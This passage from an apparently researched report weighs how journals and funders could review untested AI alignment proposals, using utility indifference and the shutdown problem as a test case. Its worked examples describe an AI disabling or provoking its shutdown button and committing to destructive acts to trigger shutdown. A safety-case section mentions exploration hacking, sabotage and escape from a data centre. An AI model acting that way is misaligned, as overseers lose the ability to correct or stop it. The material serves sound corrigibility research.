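arXiv's published rules do not settle this. *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces and "proposals for future research" among the things arXiv typically refuses. A theorem, a formal framework or a protocol with a proof would normally count as a research article. A research agenda looks very much like a proposal for future research.

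Conceptual designs fall somewhere in between. Elazar and Antoniak describe position papers as opinionated and more reliant on earlier literature than on experiments. The 2024 preprint on guaranteed safe AI fits that description fairly well, since it combined an argument with a survey of possible components. A moderator could reasonably decide that the Scientist AI paper is a position paper or that it isn't.

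An arXiv moderator might also classify a paper proposing a new design as a position paper and ask for peer review, while the position paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS reject papers that promote their authors' own method. Engelhardt and Gorman suggested that semi-technical papers might do better at a workshop. But arXiv asks for acceptance by a journal or conference, so a workshop may not be enough.

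Under the current rule, a moderator might have refused *Risks from Learned Optimization* until it had passed peer review. Kuhle objects that a preprint server that requires peer review inherits any biases the reviewers have.

### AI-written theories on the forums

The forums have had to protect their readers too. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which set out the site's original rules, barred newcomers from using any AI-written text in their first submission. Established users could get help from AI, but they were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. One commenter asked why the site should refuse a wholly AI-written post that passed every test of quality. Another replied that people who can't write well usually can't judge writing well either, and that the AI-written posts people actually submitted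 were much worse on average.

LessWrong announced a revised policy on AI-written text in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Users can put AI-written text in marked blocks, which the site's automatic detector skips. Defenders of the policy say it is meant to preserve posts as testimony. When a person writes "I think this would probably work", readers learn what that person believes after thinking about it, but they learn much less if a model wrote the sentence. This matters a lot for a proposal with no data, because the author's confidence is part of what readers have to go on.

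A member of the site's team estimated that it gets about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and that skimming them takes 5 to 15 minutes, or roughly a minute each. In the public list of rejected posts, a critic counted only about 12 times in six months that a moderator had applied the AI rule by hand. Software had made nearly all the other rejections.

Newcomers who hope to reach the Alignment Forum through LessWrong must first satisfy LessWrong's rules. This weakens one of the best arguments for forums, that an unknown person with a good idea can find a reader there. One rejected newcomer, who wanted to post about a way of measuring alignment, said he was told that his draft was too simple and then that the new version was too complex. He said the moderator finally admitted to a policy of "not reading it in enough detail to make the call". This is only his side of the story, but a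 moderator with a minute per post could hardly read more closely.

The EA Forum has tried labelling posts instead of refusing them. At first it asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial uses while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026 it has used a detector to label posts automatically. Labels let readers decide for themselves, but they indicate only whether AI wrote the words, so a researcher with a sound argument and poor English may get the same label as somebody with no argument.

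### Conferences under strain

ICLR reports that its 2026 conference received 19,525 valid submissions and that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the conference accepted 5,355.

ICLR allowed authors and reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had marked as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. The organisers did the same for papers with a high proportion of AI text.

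Many submitted papers cited works that did not exist. Software checked the references against bibliographic databases, but it raised so many false alarms that at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference. This catches careless authors effectively, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, but it would not catch a conceptual paper with genuine references and an empty argument.

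Other conferences chose different rules. AISTATS 2026 banned AI-assisted reviewing and disregarded the reviews its detector flagged. ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers choose between allowing no AI and allowing it only for understanding papers and polishing reviews, then matched papers to reviewers based on those choices.

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, is trying to test whether authors understand their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, while the public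 list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

This rule would suit untested alignment proposals well, because a video partly replaces the evidence of effort that good prose used to provide. An author can still rehearse a script that a model wrote, so live questions would be a harder test. An author may also understand a bad idea perfectly. *How Will We Judge?* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes a related appeal from theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them.

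### AI as a reviewer

AI can also read reviews and suggest improvements. In the largest controlled experiment so far, an AI system scanned more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for ICLR 2025 before the authors saw them. It looked for vague comments, unprofessional language and complaints already addressed in the paper, then privately sent suggestions to the reviewers. A survey of such tools by the Alignment Journal reports that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Clearer reviews help authors, but these results don't show that the conference chose better papers.

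For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers a full AI review. The reviews were clearly labelled as AI-generated and contained no score or recommendation. Producing all of them took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. On a scale from −2 to +2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that nobody had considered. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was weak judgement about novelty, significance and impact. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

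People chose whether to answer the survey, so their opinions may not be typical. The pilot's organisers also ran a more objective test, in which they used a model to plant errors in 120 accepted papers and counted how many their system found. The system's detection rate was, on average, 21 percentage points higher than that of a single prompt to a model.

AAAI and ICLR papers mostly report experiments, so neither trial is a good test of how AI would review a conceptual design. The survey does suggest that AI reviewers were best at finding errors and weakest at judging importance, and disputes about untested proposals are usually about importance. Both trials used models from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so they would presumably find more errors now, but their judgement of importance may not have improved as much.

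Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, has compared AI ratings with human ones on a few dozen papers. The strongest models' overall ratings matched human ratings about as well as human ratings matched each other, although the sample was too small for a precise estimate. This is an easy standard to meet because human reviewers agree so little.

Allen-Zhu and Xu proposed in 2025 that AI should settle arguments between authors and reviewers instead of writing reviews. They reasoned that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, checking a review is easier still, and judging a dispute after both sides have made their case is easiest. Debate relies on the same idea, and both methods could fail if the judge responds to rhetoric. Allen-Zhu and Xu's experiments concerned one rejection from ICLR 2025. The Alignment Journal's organisers expect the method to work much better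 for disputes about facts than for those about a paper's importance.

If an AI reviewer decides which papers get published, it could also make its own mistakes harder to correct. In Kuhle's model, a share $s$ of papers on some yes-or-no question simply repeat an AI's answer. The rest are independent, and each is right with probability $q$. The AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but only a fraction $r$ of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, most of the accepted papers are still right as long as

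$$(1-s)\,q\,r > (1-s)(1-q) + s, \quad \text{or} \quad s < 1 - \frac{1}{q(1+r)}$$

Suppose independent papers are right 80% of the time. If the referee treats disagreement fairly, with $r = 1$, most published papers will be right until 37.5% of papers copy the AI's wrong answer. If it accepts half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the published majority is wrong even when nobody has copied the AI. Kuhle suggests that readers also draw on unreviewed preprints. The danger may be greater for untested alignment proposals than in most fields, because there is no experiment to show that the majority is wrong.

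The Alignment Journal plans to use AI in more limited ways. Its first priority is a tool that helps editors find serious errors before they send a paper to reviewers. The tool would look only for problems that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake or a failure to answer a standard counterargument. If it proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after fixing the problem or considering the criticism.

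Another tool would suggest reviewers. Conventional software relies heavily on who cites whom, so it can miss two groups who study the same problem in different words and never cite each other. A language model might find the connection, and an editor can easily dismiss a bad suggestion. This could help with alignment papers that draw on decision theory or economics when their authors don't know anyone in those fields.

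The journal also expects to buy AI reviews at about $30 each if reviewers find them useful. Reviewers would see them only after submitting their own reports, so that the AI's opinion does not influence their first impression. The journal does not intend to ban AI-written papers. For now, its organisers find that text easily identified as AI-generated tends to be poor, so they would treat such text as a reason for an editor to look more closely.

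### What a machine-checked proof settles

Checking theorems now takes much less work. In Lean, a programming language, an author can write out a theorem and its proof in full, and a program then checks that every step follows from the definitions and the basic rules of mathematics. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how elegantly it is written.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Finding enough specialists to read all 722 closely would take a long time, but a computer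 can check the formal proofs far sooner. A sign error in a step of a formal proof would make the check fail.

A reviewer still has to compare the formal statement with what the paper claims in English. Suppose an author proves in Lean that every AI with property P accepts shutdown. If no program can have property P, the theorem is true and Lean will accept the proof, but the theorem doesn't apply to any AI. A small mistake in a definition can produce a theorem like this without anyone noticing. So the reviewer has to shift attention from the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, to the few lines that contain the definitions and the theorem statement.

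Anyone who had tried to write the first version of prover-estimator debate's main theorem in Lean would probably have got stuck at the faulty step, and might have found the error before the three mathematicians did. But a successful check of the corrected version would not show that important questions about AI have stable arguments, or that human judges are free of systematic bias.

A formal proof would have ended the argument over the gaps in MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence*, but not the doubts about whether the problem mattered. The difficulty of a result, which Open Philanthropy also asked its reviewers to judge, is now even weaker evidence of its value. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model worked from about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. A difficult theorem used to be evidence that a capable person had thought its subject worth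 months of work, but now that person may have done no more than enter the problem as a prompt.

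## Which review standards could tell promising proposals from empty ones

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but reviewers still have to judge whether the proposal built on it has any substance. A useful way to test a review standard is to apply it to utility indifference, a proposed method for stopping an AI from resisting shutdown. Researchers didn't need to try the method on a real AI to find that it doesn't work, and they learned a lot from its failure.

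### The shutdown problem

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed giving it no reason to try.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a version of this idea in a three-step model. The AI takes an action $a_1$, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI takes a final action. Two scores describe what the programmers want. $U_N$ measures how well the AI does its normal job, and $U_S$ measures how properly it shuts down. The problem is to combine them so that the AI

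- shuts down if somebody presses the button,
- does not try to prevent a press,
- does not try to cause one,
- makes sure that any AI it builds also obeys the button, and
- otherwise does its normal job.

The obvious combination, which uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does, can give the AI a reason to prevent or provoke a press. Suppose the normal job is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 1, and there is a 40% chance that somebody presses the button. An AI that leaves the button alone expects $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 1 = 6.4$ points. If it can disable the button by losing 2 points, it ends up with 8, so it disables the button. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 20, leaving the button alone gives an expected 14 points, but the AI can get 20 by provoking the programmers into pressing it.

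Utility indifference adds a compensation payment $f$ to the shutdown score:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

Here $E$ is the score the AI expects if it takes action $a_1$ and then learns whether anybody pressed the button. In the example, the compensation is $10 - 1 = 9$, so a press is worth $1 + 9 = 10$ points, the same as no press. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 points and disabling it is worth 8, so the AI leaves it alone. Soares and colleagues proved that such an AI would never give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press.

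### Two failures found on paper

Soares and colleagues then showed that the same formula fails in two ways. In the first, the AI writes software to control heavy machinery. Suppose software that obeys the button allows a normal score of 10 and a shutdown score of 0. Software that ignores the button is slightly easier to write, so it allows a normal score of 10.01, but its shutdown score is −1,000 because the machines keep running.

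The AI should choose the safe software. But the compensation is $10 - 0 = 10$ for the safe software and $10.01 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}010.01$ for the unsafe software, so after a press the AI would end up with 10 points if it had chosen the safe software and 10.01 if it had chosen the unsafe one. Because the compensation cancels any penalty, however large, the AI chooses the unsafe software to gain a hundredth of a point.

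In the second failure, the AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after bad luck could prevent it. This is harmless with a coin, but an AI that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its plans went badly, so that people would shut it down.

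Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was still wide open. Carey later reached a similar conclusion about a cruder version of the method. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a small model in which the AI could still have reason to avoid situations where somebody might press the shutdown button.

Because the formula was explicit, other theorists could see which part to change. *Human Control* (2023) describes "causal indifference", in which the AI maximises

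$$E[U_N \mid \text{do(no press)}] + E[U_S \mid \text{do(press)}]$$

The word "do" means that the AI imagines somebody setting the button by hand, rather than learning the button's position. Setting the button by hand can't affect the coin, so the arm no longer helps. The shutdown score also counts in full, so the unsafe software is worth $10.01 - 1{,}000 = -989.99$ and the safe software is worth 10. The repair itself assumes, roughly, that an indifferent AI will still keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down.

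Later researchers have also used the 2015 list of requirements to judge new methods. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that its method meets four of the five, with an extension for the requirement about new AIs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the list's ban on causing a shutdown, because it might be good for an AI to encourage people to turn it off if its actions would lead to a catastrophe.

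### A stated failure condition

The easiest standard to apply would require authors to describe a counterexample or observation that would make them give up their main claim. For utility indifference, the counterexample could be any case in which the AI gains by influencing its shutdown button. Authors can write this in a paragraph, and a reviewer can assess it in minutes.

Most theorems, protocols and designs could meet this standard. It is harder for a framework to meet, but the author could name a problem that the framework must be able to express. Many research agendas would fail unless their authors said how little progress, after how many years, would count against the agenda.

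Requiring a proposal to state what would make its proposers give up their claim is a weak standard when nobody can check that condition for a long time. The designers of Scientist AI could promise to give up their claim if a highly capable version developed goals of its own, but that would not help a reviewer today. An editor could ask for a second condition that can be checked on an existing system. The Alignment Journal applies a related rule to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It declines papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

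The evidence for this standard comes from cases like utility indifference rather than controlled comparisons. The standard also doesn't show whether a proposal is important, since an author can state a clear failure condition for a trivial idea.

### Separate reviewers for correctness and relevance

Open Philanthropy used this arrangement in 2016, when outside computer scientists judged MIRI's mathematics and its own advisers judged whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. A venue that did the same could publish a correct theorem and note that its relevance was in doubt, instead of averaging the two judgments into a middling score.

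Review can also make disagreements clearer. Soares traced most of his differences with the advisers to two questions that checking proofs could not have settled: how hard it would be to align an AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and how much basic research can influence which kind of advanced AI comes first.

A single careful reviewer can sometimes judge whether a paper's results hold within its model separately from whether the model is realistic. Rif Saurous did this in a sample reviewer abstract published by the Alignment Journal, for a paper that modelled how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow. He reported that the paper's experimental results were close to its approximate solution, but said it was unclear which parameter values were realistic or whether the paper had a good model of general intelligence.

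The main cost is that relevance needs more reviewers. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between two committees' scores was 0.55 for quality and 0.27 for potential impact. By the usual formula for averaging independent reviews, raising 0.27 to 0.55 takes about

$$\frac{0.55 \times (1 - 0.27)}{0.27 \times (1 - 0.55)} \approx 3.3$$

times as many reviewers. This probably overstates the difference, because the impact question allowed only two answers. But if a paper needed two reviewers for correctness and six for relevance, it would cost $2,400 at ODYSSEY's average of $300 a review. Averaging more opinions would also do nothing about a prejudice that all the relevance reviewers share.

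### A toy model or the smallest useful experiment

This standard requires an author to work through the idea in the simplest setting where it could fail. The three-step model of shutdown and the moved-coin game that supported *Risks from Learned Optimization* are good examples. Theorists could usually comply within days or weeks and without much computing power. The standard would exclude agendas, as well as designs whose authors can't yet describe a small version.

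Small models are much more useful for refuting claims than for supporting them. If an AI with three steps to think about finds a way to abuse a formula, a more capable one probably will too. But a method that works with three steps may fail with four. Soares and colleagues thought a real solution would probably look nothing like their framework. The digit game in the 2018 debate paper had a similar limitation because it left out false statements.

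A reviewer should ask why the model is a hard case for the proposal. Letting the reviewer choose one of the cases would be better still, because an author who picks every case can keep trying until one works.

### A structured safety argument

Reviewers could ask for each alignment proposal to include a sketch of a safety case, with every assumption listed. In a safety case, developers argue step by step, with evidence, that their system is safe to use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed.

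In 2025, Buhl and her co-authors published such a sketch for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. Developers first train the AI through debate, and they continue to train it while it works. The AI works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre.

The sketch divides "this system is safe" into narrower claims until each one rests on some evidence. It also lists "defeaters", possibilities that would undermine that evidence. For example, one claim is that training has taught the AI to debate as well as it can. One defeater is that training gets stuck before then. Another is that the AI deliberately avoids trying a winning strategy, so training never reinforces it. Buhl and her co-authors call this exploration hacking and know of no reliable way to rule it out.

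Another claim is that the AI can't sabotage the research with the few errors it still makes. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions in one run, and on average at most 10 of them (0.1%) are bad. That is reassuring if successful sabotage takes 100 bad actions, but not if it takes three. The sketch assumes, pessimistically, that every error does as much harm as possible. It also has to assume that the AI cannot coordinate its errors across separate runs.

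Buhl and her co-authors left some of the evidence boxes blank, including one that should support the stability assumption behind prover-estimator debate. They say the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. A referee could recommend publishing the argument as a list of what researchers still need to find out, while rejecting it as a reason to trust a real AI.

This takes far more work than naming a failure condition. Even this long sketch examines only one of its three threats, false research, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre to similar arguments. Theorems and frameworks far from any application would do badly under this standard, because the researchers proposing them cannot describe the system that would use them.

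Industry's long use of safety cases is some evidence that they help people manage hazards. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that alignment researchers have adopted the term without enough of the practice. Aerospace engineers develop a safety case from the first design until the system's retirement, whereas alignment researchers have mostly written about whether to release a finished system. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests, rather than because of how engineers built it.

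They also warn of "paper safety", in which people complete a safety case only to approve a decision they have already made. In one published diagram, they found a claim that an AI posed no risk of new cyberattacks, supported by evidence but no argument for why that evidence was enough. The debate sketch is less open to these objections, because most of it is about training and it includes an argument linking each claim to its evidence. None of this shows that such diagrams would help journal reviewers make better decisions.

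### Registered reports

A registered report is a paper that a venue provisionally accepts before its results exist. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes a two-stage process. Authors first submit their question and a detailed plan. If reviewers approve the submission, the venue commits to publishing the final paper whether or not the results support the hypotheses. The authors then do the study and submit the results. The venue can still refuse the paper if the authors departed from the plan or drew conclusions that their evidence doesn't support.

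The first stage comes early enough for authors to fix a bad design. The commitment also removes the author's temptation to look for a more exciting result and the reviewer's temptation to reject a dull one.

There is good evidence that registered reports contain more negative results than ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They think this is plausibly because registered reports suffer less from selective publication and false positives. Authors may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

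Parapsychology offers an unusual check on review standards, because most scientists think that telepathy and similar powers do not exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should seem to succeed by chance at the usual statistical threshold. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 parapsychology papers, found that 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4% in registered reports. The 95% interval for the second figure, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes the 5% expected by chance.

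The registered report format does not seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports in psychology and neuroscience with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, and found no difference in novelty or creativity. But the sample included only 29 registered reports, and authors who volunteer for such a demanding format may be more careful anyway.

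### Trials in machine learning

Machine learning researchers tried registered reports at two NeurIPS workshops, after a small trial in computer vision. The proposals had no numerical results for reviewers to compare. According to the organisers' plan for the second workshop, published by NeurIPS, reviewers had to judge the design of the experiments and the authors' arguments from theory or earlier evidence.

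Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, list 23 papers from the first workshop, on topics such as video generation and whether making a model robust makes it less fair. A second workshop followed in 2021, and dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists none since. The workshops showed that machine learning researchers can pre-register their work, but a list of accepted papers can't show whether doing so improved the research.

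Reviewing plans before projects start is demanding for a venue. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that the venue has to find qualified reviewers before work can begin, while preregistration alone only requires someone to record the plan's date. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), which covers research on search and information systems, warns that a track for such plans could be seen as a place for failed experiments, and recommends starting with a prestigious track at an established conference.

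Two papers propose lighter versions. *Position* (2024), a paper about negative results in machine learning, suggests that reviewers make a first decision without seeing the results and a final one that takes them into account. For experiments with AI agents, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that venues at least ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Reviewers would also ask how many combinations of models and prompts the authors tried.

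### Whether registered reports suit conceptual work

In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, a reader suggested registered reports, which journals accept for their design instead of their results. One of the Alignment Journal's organisers replied that this was probably a low priority. He expected conceptual work to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology or economics, and compared using registered reports for it to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics.

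He is mostly right about proofs. A reader can check a proof without knowing how many others the author attempted, but to judge a surprising experimental result, a reader needs to know how many other experiments the researchers ran. The analysis of the coin and the mechanical arm also takes a few lines, so reviewing a plan for it would take longer than doing it.

But theorists can select their results too. Suppose 20 of them try the same bad idea, each in a small model of their own, and it happens to work in one model in five. On average, four will have an encouraging result to publish. If the other 16 publish nothing, readers will see only the four papers in favour of the idea, and all four could be entirely correct.

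Registered reports would do little to stop theorists from reporting only the models that work, because a theorist can try many models quickly and then register the one that succeeded. The Alignment Journal's invitation to submit failed formalisations is a more direct remedy. The case for registered reports is much stronger for empirical work that tests a conceptual claim, which the journal also accepts. In a study of debate, for example, reviewers could agree in advance on the judges, the questions, the length of the speeches and how accurate the judges must be for debate to count as a success.

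Exploratory work still has to come first. Kenton and colleagues discovered only during training that their critic needed a word limit, which they could not have anticipated in a plan. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), which models how AI research and peer review influence each other, likewise presents registered reports as a different way to earn a commitment to publish and does not assume that all exploratory research could use them.

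A format proposed for software engineering might suit alignment theorists better. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci, 2026) suggests that authors publish a reviewed "Registered Proposal" containing an idea and a method for testing it. The following year, anyone could submit a shorter report of the results. A theorist without the computing power to test an idea could then get credit for stating it well, and a laboratory could get credit for refuting it. The obvious risk is that nobody tests the idea. Reviewers would also have to judge whether a question is worth asking, which is what they agree on least.

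### Forecasts that somebody scores later

A venue could ask each reviewer for the probability that a specific event will happen. For utility indifference, the question could have been whether anyone would publish, within two years, a case in which the AI gains by influencing the shutdown button. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone published such a case in time, a reviewer who had said 80% would score $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$, and one who had said 30% would score 0.49. A reviewer who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

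This standard would show which reviewers to trust, so an editor could give their forecasts more weight. It would also expose proposals for which nobody can think of a worthwhile question. It wouldn't exclude any proposal by itself.

It takes many forecasts to learn much about a forecaster's judgement. Before the 2016 reviews, Soares gave the three finished papers chances of 10%, 20% and 8% of impressing the external reviewers. Only the first did. His squared errors were 0.81, 0.04 and about 0.01, for an average of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. But almost all of that error comes from one paper with one published external review, so it is weak evidence about his judgement.

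Open Philanthropy later had its own staff attach forecasts to grants. Javier Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, scored more than 700 of them and found an average Brier score of about 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. The exercise shows that a funder can collect and score forecasts as part of its ordinary work.

A reviewer can make a forecast in minutes, but somebody has to keep the records for years and then judge whether it came true. That judgment is easy if the forecast was that a critic would publish a counterexample, but very hard if it was that a theory would make AI safer. Reviewers may also make their own forecasts come true, for instance by rejecting a paper they predict nobody will build on.

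### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the proposals that clearly fall short, and the funder draws lots among the rest. Some funders accept the few best proposals outright and use the lottery only for the middle group. The reasoning is that reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones but often disagree about which strong one is best, so a draw may lose little and at least treats applicants equally.

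New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't separate applications of similar quality. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*. In their survey, 63% supported the lottery and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

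These results show that many researchers will accept a lottery, but not that it funds better research. A lottery also doesn't separate promising proposals from empty ones, so if a third of the proposals that pass the threshold are empty, about a third of the grants will go to them. But it can prevent reviewers from using a shared taste, such as a dislike of work without experiments, to choose among the proposals that pass.

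A lottery would also help with the problem of reviewers making their own forecasts come true by influencing which proposals get funded. Chance would decide which proposals in the draw get money, so a funder could collect reviewers' forecasts beforehand and compare them with what the winners achieved. It could also compare winners with losers to estimate how much difference the grants made.

A lottery is much less suitable for a journal, because readers take acceptance as a sign that a paper is sound. A journal could still use one to decide which plausible papers get scarce expert reviewers first.

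### Three cases compared

The table applies these standards to utility indifference, to debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and to an invented agenda called Value Resonance. Its author writes that an AI will be safe when its values are in "dynamic resonance" with those of society. The paper is 60 pages long and cites the leading researchers, but none of its claims could turn out to be wrong, because the author would call any good behavior resonance and any bad behavior incomplete resonance.

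| Standard | Utility indifference | Debate (2018) | Value Resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated failure condition | Passes; the coin and machinery cases then refute it | Passes; a lie that is hard to refute counts against it | Fails, because every outcome fits |
| Separate reviewers | Mathematics correct; useful mainly as a lesson | Theorem correct; relevance disputed | Nothing to check for correctness; might still seem relevant |
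| Toy model or small experiment | Passes, and the model exposes the flaws | Passes, but the digit game omits false statements | Fails, unless reviewers accept a loose illustration |
| Structured safety argument | Fails on new AIs and on causing shutdown | Incomplete, with important evidence missing | Fails if reviewers question each box |
| Registered report | Poor fit; the analysis is quicker than the planning | Good fit for experiments with judges | Fails at the first stage, which needs a testable hypothesis |
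| Scored forecasts | Easy to settle within a few years | Partly settled by experiments | Only its popularity is easy to forecast |
| Partial lottery | In the draw if it passes the threshold | In the draw if it passes the threshold | In the draw if it fools the reviewers |

The standards lead to the most different decisions on utility indifference. A journal that asked for a failure condition and a toy model would have good reason to publish it, while a company that asked for a structured safety argument would have to refuse to use it. Both decisions would be right, because the journal wants ideas other researchers can learn from and the company needs a method that works.

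In 2018, a reviewer who required a complete safety argument would have rejected the debate proposal, while one who required only a small experiment would have accepted it. Rejection would have kept an unproven method out of the journal, but it might also have discouraged the later work that identified the obfuscated arguments problem and then partly repaired the theory.

### How an author could game each standard

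Value Resonance could improve those results without improving its idea. Asked for a failure condition, it could cite the discovery that advanced AI has no values of any kind. This condition is definite, but it would distinguish resonance from hardly any rival theory. The reviewer should ask which rival theory predicts a different result.

An empty proposal could include a correct theorem about two systems that influence each other, such as a pair of pendulums. Reviewers who judge correctness would approve the theorem, and reviewers who judge relevance might assume that somebody else had checked its connection to AI. This mistake is easier to make when the two judgements are separate, so an editor would have to make one person responsible for checking the connection. A simulation of the pendulums, with one labelled "society", could also pass as a toy model.

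In a structured safety argument, the author could draw an impressive diagram that supports the claim "resonance persists after release" with a survey of experts who expect it to persist. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about missing arguments applies here, because a reviewer should ask why such a survey would be evidence at all. The author could also leave out the most serious defeater, and the omission would be hard to notice in a long diagram.

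A registered report could test something true but irrelevant, such as whether people prefer an AI that appears to share their values. The venue would then have to publish the result, and the author could cite a rigorous study in support of the whole agenda. Authors can game forecasts in a similar way if they choose the question. An author who suggests "Will at least five papers cite this work within two years?" can ask friends to write some of those papers.

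Lotteries reward volume. If a third of the proposals that pass the threshold win a grant, one proposal has a 33% chance. An author who gets five versions past the reviewers has a chance of about

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

of winning at least once. A language model can write the other four versions in minutes, so a funder that uses a lottery would need to limit the number of applications from each person and check for near-copies submitted under other names.
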